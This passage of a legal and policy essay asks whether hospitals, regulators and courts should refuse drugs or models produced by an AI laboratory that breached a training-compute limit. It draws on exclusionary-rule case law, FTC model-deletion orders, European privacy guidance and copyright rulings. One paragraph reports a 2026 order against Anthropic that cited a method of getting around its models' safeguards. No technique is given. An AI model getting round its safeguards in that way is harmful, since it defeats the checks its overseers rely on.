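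In *Janis*, the federal government used evidence that local police had seized unlawfully. Los Angeles police used a defective warrant to seize $4,940 and betting records from Max Janis, a suspected bookmaker. An officer telephoned the federal tax authority, which calculated five days of bets from the records, multiplied the daily average by 77 and assessed about $89,000 in gambling tax. The Supreme Court allowed this use of the records by five votes to three. It reasoned that state and federal criminal courts would already exclude them, and that a federal tax case fell outside the officer's "zone of primary interest". The Court added in a footnote that the exclusionary rule does not apply when a private party or a foreign government commits the wrong.

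The majority also argued that extending exclusion would be unjustified whether or not it deters the police. If exclusion from criminal trials already deters them strongly, excluding the same evidence from a tax case adds little, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to extend it. Something similar could be true of AI. If insurers and medicines agencies already refuse a company's drug, a journal that also rejects the paper probably changes the company's plans very little.

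However, *Burdeau* and *Janis* rest on different grounds, and neither gives a hospital a general excuse. *Burdeau* depends on whom the Fourth Amendment binds. That reasoning doesn't apply to a statute limiting training computation, which would bind private laboratories directly. *Janis* depends on what the wrongdoer cares about. That reasoning does apply, but it can favour refusal. The officer who searched Janis had little to gain from a federal tax bill, so s in the earlier formula was close to zero. A drug company, however, may have trained its model precisely to sell to hospitals. Those sales would then be its zone of primary interest, and s would be high.

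The "silver platter" doctrine provides another reason for caution. Until 1960, it let federal prosecutors use evidence that state police had seized illegally, as long as no federal official took part in the search. Prosecutors therefore had no reason to discourage such searches and some reason to want more of them. *Elkins v. United States* (1960) ended the practice in criminal trials.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *United States v. Janis*, thought the majority had revived the "silver platter" doctrine, which had let federal prosecutors use evidence that state police seized illegally. He pointed out that police and tax officials regularly cooperated on gambling cases, and quoted the officer's testimony that he "probably would" call the tax authority about every major bookmaker with a lot of cash. The majority left Janis free to prove that federal officials had taken part in the search.

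A buyer's innocence therefore depends partly on its purchasing habits. A hospital that buys one drug and learns about the illegal training run years later had no part in the breach. A health service that keeps buying from laboratories it suspects of exceeding the limit is much more like the federal prosecutors before 1960, even if it never asks anyone to break the law.

### Balancing in Canada and Europe

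Canadian courts moved towards exclusion as American courts were retreating from it. When Oaks wrote, Canadian judges could hardly ever exclude evidence because of how the police had obtained it. Under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, judges must exclude evidence obtained in breach of the Charter if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute.

In *R v Grant* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to weigh how serious the state's misconduct was, how much it affected the accused person's protected interests, and how much society gains from a trial on the merits. The Court said the aim is to protect the long-term reputation of the justice system, not to punish the police. This is the integrity argument that American courts have mostly abandoned.

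Under the *Grant* test, courts may admit or exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. Toronto police had unlawfully detained Donnohue Grant and got him to say that he was carrying a gun. The Court admitted the gun as evidence because the police had not acted abusively and the law on detention was unclear. In *R v Harrison*, decided the same day, an officer had stopped a car without proper grounds and then given misleading testimony about the stop, so the Court excluded the 35 kilograms of cocaine found in the car. Courts evidently can exclude evidence even when it is useful, though the public loses less when one drug courier goes free than when thousands of patients go without treatment. A medicines agency that used the *Grant* test would probably accept a drug for an otherwise untreatable disease but might well refuse a slightly better painkiller.

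The European Court of Human Rights leaves most questions about evidence to national courts and considers whether the trial as a whole was fair. It is much stricter about evidence obtained through torture or other ill-treatment. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), a police officer had threatened Magnus Gäfgen with severe pain unless he revealed the location of a boy he had kidnapped. Gäfgen told the police where to find the boy, who was already dead. The German court excluded the statements he made under the threat but admitted the body and tyre tracks that police had found because of those statements. The European Court ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment. It still found the trial fair, by eleven votes to six, because Gäfgen had confessed again in court after being told that his earlier statements would not be used as evidence, and the conviction rested on the new confession.

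Ten years later, in *Ćwik v Poland* (2020), the same court extended this protection to wrongs committed by private people. Members of a criminal gang had tortured a man and recorded what he said, and Polish courts used the recording to convict someone else. The European Court found the trial unfair, although no official had taken part in the torture. *Burdeau* would not have required this result. Some wrongs are apparently so grave that a court should refuse evidence obtained through them, whoever committed them and whether or not refusal deters anyone. An oversized training run that hurt nobody is far less grave than torture, so this reasoning gives hospitals little reason to reject the drug.

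### Does exclusion deter the police?

If deterrence justifies exclusion, it should be possible to show that exclusion deters police misconduct. In *Janis*, the Supreme Court reviewed the available studies and concluded that none had established whether it did. Good comparisons had also become nearly impossible, because *Mapp* had imposed the rule on every state at once.

In the most thorough of the early studies, Oaks examined Cincinnati police records from 1956 to 1967, covering five years before *Mapp* and six years after it. Arrests and convictions for drug and weapons offences showed no visible response to the ruling. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but gambling raids had started to fall in 1959, two years before the ruling. Arrest figures are also a rough measure of whether searches were lawful, because police who learned to search lawfully could have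 made as many arrests as before.

Illinois had applied an exclusionary rule since long before 1950, so its police had plenty of time to adjust. Yet Oaks reports that on 12 sample days in 1969, Chicago judges threw out the evidence against 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of those accused of carrying concealed weapons, and those defendants went free. This is good evidence that exclusion had not stopped illegal searches for these offences. It can't show that exclusion had no effect, because nobody counted the searches that officers decided not to make.

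Part of the explanation may be that officers didn't always want a conviction. Oaks cites fieldwork by Wayne LaFave, who observed that exclusion doesn't deter police who don't want to prosecute the person they arrest. An officer who raids a gambling den to harass its owner or confiscate the equipment achieves his aim even if a court later excludes the evidence. Similarly, the trading firm that uses an illegal model only for its own investments can profit even if other institutions refuse the model's benefits.

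Exclusion may also have led some officers to lie. Oaks describes a study in which Columbia law students compared misdemeanour drug cases in New York City from a six-month period before *Mapp* with cases from the same months a year later. Among uniformed officers, the share of arrests in which they reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect fell by 22 percentage points. Reports that the suspect had dropped the drugs or was holding them in plain view, which would make the arrest lawful, rose from 28% to 40%. The students suspected that officers were inventing grounds for arrest. Some police and prosecutors told Oaks that officers had instead begun rushing at suspects to make them panic and throw the drugs away. Similarly, AI developers who fear refusal might falsify their training records, which would make breaches harder to detect.

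Later researchers concentrated on how often prosecutions fail because evidence is excluded. *The Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule* (Nardulli, 1983) examined about 7,500 criminal cases in nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants asked judges to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Prosecutors lost only 46 cases, or less than 0.6%, because of the rules on searches, confessions and identifications combined. Most of the lost cases involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in prison.

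These figures are consistent with the ones from Chicago. Oaks's 1969 percentages cover only the few offences in which he found requests to exclude evidence were heavily concentrated, while Nardulli's cover all kinds of cases. In *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (1987), Nardulli studied 2,759 Chicago cases and attributed only 1.77% of lost cases to exclusion.

Nardulli's court files would not show any cases that prosecutors dropped before court because they expected to lose the evidence, or any searches that defence lawyers agreed not to challenge in return for a lighter charge. The first gap looks small, at least in federal cases. GAO's *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), a study by Congress's audit office, found that search problems explained only 0.4% of prosecutors' decisions not to charge a defendant.

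The larger difficulty is that Nardulli's studies can't show whether exclusion deters the police. Judges might seldom exclude evidence because the police have learned to obey the law, or because judges are reluctant to free guilty people. The studies do show that refusal can seem to sacrifice little if one counts only what institutions actually refuse.

Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, looked for harms that such a count would miss. When the Supreme Court decided *Mapp*, 24 states already excluded illegally obtained evidence and 24 did not, so they could compare states that had to change with states that didn't. According to the abstract, the change increased crime by 3% for larceny to 30% for assault, with the main effect in smaller cities. They attribute the increase to police making fewer searches and turning to methods that officers considered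 less effective.

If this is right, exclusion changed police behaviour a great deal. But crime rates don't show whether the police gave up only illegal searches or also lawful ones that seemed risky. The comparison is also sound only if crime would otherwise have followed the same path in both groups of states through the 1960s, when much else was changing. The largest increase was in assault, which is odd because proving an assault rarely depends on finding a hidden object. The result is suggestive, but it would be unwise to rely on the 30% figure.

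Oaks and Rubin would prefer damages to excluding evidence. Oaks proposed a practical right to sue the officers responsible or their employers, and Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009) describes a similar proposal by Rubin. Police departments can pay damages, but a bankrupt AI laboratory could not.

Refusing to use AI developed in breach of a limit might deter developers more than excluding evidence deters the police. A patrol officer often has only seconds to decide whether to search, and doesn't lose his own money if a court excludes the evidence. A laboratory plans a large training run for months, can ask its lawyers about the consequences and would itself lose money if institutions refused the product. But researchers have had many thousands of criminal cases to study and still can't say how much exclusion deters. Breaches of a limit on AI training would presumably be far rarer,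 so institutions that refused the resulting AI might never find out whether this deterred developers.

### Applying the three limits to the drug

American evidence law would not require a hospital to refuse the drug. But suppose a country adopted a rule of refusal that did bind hospitals, with the same three limits.

An independent source would be a second laboratory that found the same molecule with a lawful model and knew nothing about the first laboratory's work. Hospitals could buy the drug from the second laboratory. If its scientists started work after reading the first laboratory's paper, then, following *Murray*, they would have to show that they would have studied the molecule anyway, perhaps with dated research records. The clinical trials independently confirm that the drug works, but they wouldn't count as an independent source, because nobody would have tested this molecule if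 the unlawful model hadn't proposed it.

Inevitable discovery would cover a drug that a lawful competitor was about to find. In *Nix*, volunteers were already searching. A drug case might be comparable if a competitor had a closely related compound in laboratory tests. A general claim that lawful AI would eventually have found the molecule shouldn't be enough, since people could say that about almost any discovery.

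If hospitals applied this limit, they could accept drugs that patients would soon have had anyway, but would have to refuse drugs that nobody else was close to finding. The limit makes sense in a criminal trial, where the purpose is to leave the prosecution no better off than if the police had obeyed the law, but in a hospital it would do the most harm to patients who have no alternative.

Attenuation is less likely to help than the years of trials between the model's output and the first prescription suggest. The warrant in *Strieff* existed before the illegal stop and was unconnected to it, whereas trials and approval are the ordinary route to market, which the laboratory always meant to take. The laboratory also deliberately hid its training run, which counts heavily against it. A court applying the *Strieff* factors strictly would probably find the link between the breach and the drug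 too direct to ignore.

The link would be even closer for any new drug the regulator obtained by running the seized weights, because each run uses the product of the breach directly, however many years have passed. Models trained on the first model's outputs would also raise the problem of how many steps from the breach the taint should extend.

Somebody would also have to prove where each molecule came from. If American prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, they must later prove that their evidence against him came from a wholly independent source, according to Justia's summary of the law. It would make sense to place the same burden on a developer, because it has the training logs and research notes. But if the laboratory has closed and nobody kept its records, there may be no proof either way, and whether patients get the drug would depend on who has the burden of proof.

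## What do regulators and courts do with AI models built unlawfully?

Regulators have sometimes made companies delete AI models trained on data the companies had no right to use. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the gains of a wrong. It goes further than excluding evidence from a trial, which doesn't destroy the evidence. It is the closest thing in current law to refusing the benefits of an unlawfully built model, though almost all the cases so far concern personal data or copyright, not dangerous training runs.

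### What the FTC made companies delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, first ordered model deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to use face recognition only if users turned it on, then turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. Everalbum also kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that Everalbum trained a face-recognition model on its users' photos, both for its own app and for business customers. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos it should not have kept, the face data it had created without consent, and any models it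 had developed "in whole or in part" from users' information.

Kurbo and its parent company WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, used a weight-loss app to collect personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. As Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain, a 2022 order required the companies to destroy the data and every model they had built with it, and to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

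The 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about how the company used a model as well as how it got the data. Its face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals, and the FTC charged that the system was biased and unlawful. Rite Aid had to delete the customers' images and any models derived from them. According to a review in Jotwell, it also had to tell third parties that had received the data to delete their own models.

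Companies certify their own compliance with deletion orders. In a written response about the Everalbum settlement, the FTC said that the company had to provide sworn statements confirming each deletion. The orders that Gesser and colleagues discuss set deadlines of 90 days or less. The FTC was relying on the word of companies it had just accused of deceiving their customers. A sworn statement makes lying riskier, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in secret, and no inspector can prove that a company kept no copy.

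Everalbum stayed in business after the deletion. The company, which also used the name Paravision, later filed a compliance report describing the work of a research subsidiary in Canada and its rules for customers who use its technology. A violator that survives can train another model on lawful data, so it loses the time and money that retraining takes but can stay in the field.

### Why delete the model as well as the data?

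A trained model keeps much of what it learned from its training data even after the developer deletes that data. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 passages word for word from its training data. A model can also infer new information about people, such as their health or politics, even if the developer never had their data.

Deleting only the data is also a weak deterrent. A company usually collects data to build something, and once it has the model, the data is worth much less. When the FTC settled with Google in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, it imposed a fine and let Google keep the resulting algorithm. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not reverse the increase in the algorithm's value. He later praised the Everalbum order for making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

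Deletion is also practical for a regulator, because it doesn't have to work out what the model is worth. The FTC has had fewer alternatives since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money through its main power to seek injunctions. The *Jotwell* reviewer, Margot Kaminski, suggests that some commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they were losing. Her explanation fits the later orders better than the earlier ones, since the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement three months before the ruling.

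The legal basis for deletion remains largely untested. Companies agreed to these orders in settlements, and Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on deletion as of 2025. He thinks the remedy should survive *AMG*, because an order to delete a model concerns future conduct and doesn't involve money.

The FTC never applied the deletion remedy consistently. Its 2023 order against the camera company Ring required deletion "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". That year it also accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train its Alexa assistant. It let Amazon keep the models already trained and restricted only future training.

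### OkCupid and Clarifai

More recently, the FTC seems to have moved away from deletion. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai, and OkCupid gave the company about three million user photos to train face-recognition models. The FTC alleged that sharing the photos broke OkCupid's privacy promises, and that OkCupid and its affiliate Match spent years hiding it and tried to obstruct the investigation.

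The settlement filed on March 30, 2026 was milder than Everalbum's. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices and makes them keep records and file reports. It doesn't require anyone to delete data or models, and Clarifai isn't a party to it. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on the day of the filing that data deletion and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

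Clarifai has apparently deleted the photos and any models trained on them, although no published order required it to. It certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, and on April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. On April 15, the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) described the OkCupid settlement to a Senate committee without mentioning deletion.

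The deletion also came almost twelve years after Clarifai obtained the photos. Clarifai didn't tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. A face-recognition model from 2014 would have been badly out of date by 2026, so if the models were that old, Clarifai had probably already made most of the money it ever would from them.

One remark and one settlement aren't enough to show that the FTC has abandoned the remedy. The agency still orders companies to delete data, and in September 2025 it told the toy maker Apitor to delete children's personal information unless their parents consented to its use. But according to its testimony, the FTC also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate customer reviews, partly to reassure the AI industry. A developer deciding whether to break a rule will notice such things, and will think deletion is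 less likely if a commissioner publicly calls it extreme.

### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend mainly criticizes the words "in whole or in part." He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because it condemns a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

This matters a great deal for large language models, though it may not have mattered much for Everalbum or Cambridge Analytica, whose specialised models depended heavily on the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend estimates that Shakespeare's complete works contain about 1.2 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had somehow been unlawful, roughly one token in 11 million would have been grounds for deleting the whole model, and so would a single unlawfully used blog post. Yet the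 model could presumably have written software and translated documents just as well without Shakespeare.

Unlike model deletion, traditional disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must provide evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion and unlawful data contributed 0.1% of its value, or $10 million. Deleting the model would cost its owner a thousand times what the owner gained from the unlawful data. If the harm was also about $10 million, Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which divides the harm by the probability of being held liable, would justify a $10 billion loss only if regulators caught one violation in a thousand.

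Wilf-Townsend expects two bad effects from such a rule. Companies might not build useful models, since it is hard to be sure that trillions of training tokens contain nothing unlawful. And anyone with a small claim could threaten a company with the loss of its main asset and demand a large settlement, regardless of the harm they had suffered.

He proposes that judges first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. They would then consider how culpable the developer was, how deletion would affect the claimant, the developer and third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Narrower remedies include filtering the model's output, training it further, and "unlearning", an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model.

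Kaminski objects that estimating value brings back the difficulty that made deletion attractive. That's a fair point, but the estimate often needn't be precise. John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* clearly doesn't account for much of GPT-4's value, and the Facebook data clearly accounted for most of Cambridge Analytica's. The test would be harder to apply to cases between these, such as a general medical model whose developer unlawfully obtained the best tenth of its data.

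The objection is weaker in the case of the laboratory that exceeded a limit on computation. Its training data was lawful, but the training run was not, and that run produced the entire model. A laboratory that went 1% over the limit could still argue that a lawful model would have been almost as good, but one that used a hundred times the limit could not. Since it hid the run, its culpability would also count against it. But the model might be spared deletion because of the effect on third parties, if the model could find treatments for other patients. Narrower remedies would be less useful here than in a data case, because there are no particular documents for the model to unlearn.

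### When deletion hits the wrong firm

Wilf-Townsend worries mostly about the size of the penalty, while Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, also worries about who bears it. As *Jotwell* summarises her argument, deletion often has little effect on the wrongdoer, because many companies take part in building an AI system. One might collect the data, another train a general model on it, a third adapt that model for hospitals, and a fourth sell the result. If a regulator orders the general model deleted, the hospitals lose their software, while the company that collected the data unlawfully may have taken its money and left.

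The OkCupid case partly fits this description. The FTC accused OkCupid of breaking its promises to users, but Clarifai was the one that deleted its models. Clarifai had asked for the photos, though, so it was involved too. A hospital that rented face-recognition software from Clarifai and knew nothing about the OkCupid photos would be a better example.

Lee also argues that regulators use one name for two different remedies. Deleting a model because of its unlawful training data takes back the gains of wrongdoing. Deleting a model because it keeps hurting people is more like recalling a faulty car, which the manufacturer may have to do even if it did nothing wrong. This matches the earlier distinction between a model's origin and its safety, and Rite Aid's order combined the two. Recalls usually range from warning labels and repairs to refunds and an end to production, so a regulator can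 protect people without destroying a useful product. Lee accepts that harsher measures may be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

The effect on innocent firms does have some benefit, however. Gesser and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend that buyers of AI find out what data a supplier used and whether it had permission to use it. Buyers have a reason to do so only because they could lose the model. If enough of them ask, a developer that used unlawfully obtained data will find it harder to sell anything, even before a regulator gets involved. This works only for buyers who can realistically check, and a small clinic using a product three steps removed from the original training run probably can't.

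### Three situations in European privacy law

European regulators have set out more systematically how unlawful training affects later use. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, responded to Ireland's request for guidance on AI models with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion deals with developers who trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

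| Situation | How the unlawful training affects later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model, which still contains personal data | It depends on the case, and may make the later use unlawful too |
| Another company runs the model, which still contains personal data | It depends partly on whether that company checked how the developer trained it |
| Someone runs the model after the developer has made it anonymous | It should have no effect under the GDPR |

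When a developer that trained a model unlawfully keeps using it, regulators have to decide whether training and use are separate activities. Companies often justify using personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people whose data they use. The European Data Protection Board says this assessment should take unlawful training into account, for instance because people would not have expected the later use.

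If a company other than the developer runs the model, it must show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB expects it to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. How thoroughly it must check depends on the risk to the people whose data the developer used. The developer's declaration that it obeyed privacy law is relevant but not conclusive. This standard is stricter than *Burdeau* because the EDPB expects even an innocent user to have asked some questions.

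If an unlawfully trained model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A developer can't meet that standard just by asserting that the model is anonymous.

That makes sense for protecting the people in the data, because the model no longer exposes them, but it does less to deter developers. A developer could train on data it had no right to, anonymise the finished model and keep most of the benefit. But regulators can still act against the original training. They can fine the developer, limit its use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate.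 They may consider how serious the breach was, how much data it involved and whether retraining would fix the problem. The EDPB's approach therefore already includes much of the balancing that Wilf-Townsend wants American judges to do.

Some national laws are less flexible. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code bars anyone from using data processed in violation of privacy rules, which is close to an exclusionary rule for data.

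Suppose the laboratory's breach had been training the model on patients' records without permission. European regulators might order the laboratory to erase the model. But the drug contains nobody's records, so on the EDPB's reasoning, privacy law would give a hospital no reason to refuse the drug.

### What copyright courts have done

In copyright disputes so far, developers have lost files and money, but not whole models. The largest example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded and its copies of them, but it kept its Claude models. This matched the judge's earlier ruling, which faulted how the company got the books but not the training. An order in the FTC's wording would have covered any model trained even partly on those files.

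In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times wants the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. American copyright law may permit such an order but doesn't require one, Wilf-Townsend explains. A judge would first ask whether the newspaper had suffered an injury that money couldn't repair, and would then weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Since hundreds of millions of people use these models, the public interest would be a serious obstacle to destroying them.

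European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court in London considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The court rejected this argument because the model's weights don't store the photographs. Getty won a narrow part of its trademark claim over watermarks in generated images.

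A week later, a regional court in Munich reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying them. The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

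These rulings matter for refusal because they determine whether a court can act against a model itself. If the model contains copies of the works it was trained on, each country can do so. If it doesn't, a developer can train it in a country with permissive rules and sell it in a stricter one. Neither view would give a court grounds to ban the laboratory's drug, because the drug doesn't reproduce anyone's photographs or lyrics.

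### What AI laws say about a model built in breach

AI-specific laws mostly address danger and contain much less about models with an unlawful history. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Withdrawal stops further supply and recall takes the product out of service, but neither requires the provider to erase the weights. The Act as passed also doesn't prohibit large training runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer who concealed such a run would breach the Act by failing to meet those duties, not by building the model.

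American federal law provides even less guidance. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Congress has passed no general law for halting AI systems, and that state AI laws mainly require reports, assessments or disclosures from companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication *Transformer*, compares the three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward as of early December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. But a power to block dangerous models doesn't settle what should happen to a model that a developer built unlawfully but inspectors then find safe.

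Deletion works only if somebody controls all the copies, which is a further difficulty for a treaty that limits training, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted. If a violator published the model's weights before inspectors arrived, a court could still punish the violator, but ordering it to delete the model would achieve little.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may start again. The survey is about interrupting systems that are already running, so it doesn't directly address how the law treats unlawful training, but a regulator holding an unlawfully built model would need answers to the same questions.

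A case from June 2026 shows why it matters whether an order against a model can be reversed. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a method of getting around their safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method, and restored access by July 1. Nobody accused Anthropic of training these models unlawfully, but if the government had ordered it to delete them, a fix three weeks later couldn't have brought them back.

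The regulator in the drug case faces a similar choice between locking the weights away and destroying them. If the weights are locked away, they could still be used to find more drugs later, but someone could steal them, and the next developer could hope that institutions will eventually relent.

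## Should refusal extend to later models and discoveries?

A regulator that locks away the laboratory's model weights still has to decide what to do about everything the model has already produced. A drug discovered with the model contains no part of it, and a second model trained on its outputs may share none of its weights. Intellectual property law has faced a similar problem for decades, because people often infringe rights while making products that do not themselves infringe.

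In *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, Lemley (2017) describes a scientist who uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a drug. The research may infringe the microscope patent, but the drug doesn't. Lemley found that trade secret, patent and copyright law differ greatly in how they treat such products, and he doubted that anyone had planned the differences.

### When the finished product breaks no rule

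Trade secret law goes furthest in extending liability to later work. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), a company learned a rival's secrets while negotiating to buy the rival, then entered the market on its own. It used the rival's confidential patent applications partly to make its own design different. The court still held it liable, because the secrets had given it a commercial advantage. Trade secret law even protects "negative know-how", or knowledge of what doesn't work. By this logic, if the unlawful model had ruled out 9,900 of 10,000 molecules, a drug that chemists then found among the other 100 would be tainted too, even if they hadn't used the model again.

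Patent law usually doesn't restrict a finished product just because infringement helped develop it, and even encourages competitors to study a patented product and design around it. But some patent owners have asked for "reach-through royalties", which depend on the value of what an infringer discovered with a patented research tool. In *Integra v. Merck* (2003), a US appeals court suggested that a tool for identifying drug candidates may be worth more than one that confirms a known candidate's safety. An AI model that proposed the molecule would be the more valuable type of tool. Lemley considers the legal status of these royalties unclear, though a jury once awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used Monsanto's patented soybeans in research, before DuPont had brought its own product to market.

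Copyright law was more lenient when Lemley wrote. Courts would not ban or penalise a finished work that contained none of the original, even if its maker had copied the original while making it. A recent AI case makes that leniency less certain. The startup Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. Ross's tool showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright, and never the headnotes.

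In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. The law firm FKKS explains that the trial judge had already rejected Ross's defence that the copying was only an intermediate step, and had distinguished the case from older software cases that allowed such copying. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

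The appeal was about originality and fair use, so the court didn't have to decide whether anyone could ban a search engine that displays no copied material. Ross had gone out of business anyway. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

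### The head-start injunction

Trade secret law also limits how long refusal lasts through the head-start injunction, which bans a product for the amount of development time the wrongdoing saved. Lemley cites a 2008 case in which a court banned a product for five months, its estimate of how much longer the defendant would have taken to reach the market without the stolen secrets.

Suppose the laboratory's unlawful model found the drug in January 2030, and its research records show a lawful model would have found it in September. Trials take six years either way. The breach saved eight months, so a court would bar the laboratory from selling the drug between January and September 2036. If the court learned of the breach only in June 2036, after five months of sales, it could ban sales for just the remaining three months and make the laboratory pay a royalty for the other five.

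An eight-month ban leaves patients no worse off than if the laboratory had obeyed the law. But a patient who needs the drug in January 2036 would still have to wait for it, even though it already exists.

An eight-month ban is also a weak deterrent on its own. If the breach lets the laboratory start sales eight months early, and each month is worth $10 million, the laboratory gains $80 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost of the ban is $40 million. The ban would have to last 16 months to cancel the expected gain, and patients would then be worse off than if the breach had never happened.

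If no lawful model could have found the drug, the head start never ends and the ban would be permanent. Some courts have issued permanent injunctions in trade secret cases, but Lemley thinks they go beyond what even the broadest theory of causation could justify. The head-start rule is hardest on patients who have no alternative, as the inevitable discovery rule from evidence law would be if applied to drugs.

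### Lemley's three factors

Lemley would decide how far a remedy reaches by looking at the infringer's state of mind, the chance of detecting the infringement, and the value of what the infringer added.

State of mind matters because a penalty can deter only people who choose to infringe. Punishing accidents mostly discourages legitimate business. Detection matters because, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula for fines, the penalty must be larger when violators are less likely to be caught. These two factors explain why trade secret law reaches so far, since people usually steal secrets deliberately and use them in secret. Most patent defendants, by contrast, sell their products openly, and few patent suits accuse them of copying.

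The more the infringer's contribution makes the final product valuable in its own right, the more reluctant Lemley is to ban it or give its profits to someone else. He warns against banning drugs or computer programs because of how their makers created them. The owner of the microscope patent should be paid for the microscope's contribution but shouldn't control the drug.

The laboratory deliberately exceeded the limit and hid the run, so two of the factors favour a remedy that extends to the drug. The drug's value weighs heavily against a ban. Lemley would presumably make the laboratory pay and let hospitals prescribe the drug.

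His reasoning about contribution doesn't fully apply to the laboratory, though. He wants to protect the reward for the scientist's own creativity, which the microscope only assisted, but the unlawful model may have done most of the laboratory's creative work. That would weaken the laboratory's claim to the profits, but it wouldn't reduce the patients' need for the drug.

### A rule for models trained on other models

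Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang think AI needs a different test. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, they describe a developer who trains a model on copyrighted books, filters its outputs to remove anything recognisable, and trains a second model on what is left. After several rounds, no author could show that the latest model had copied her book. They propose a five-step rule.

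1. A court finds that the developer of the first model trained it unlawfully. Suspicion isn't enough.
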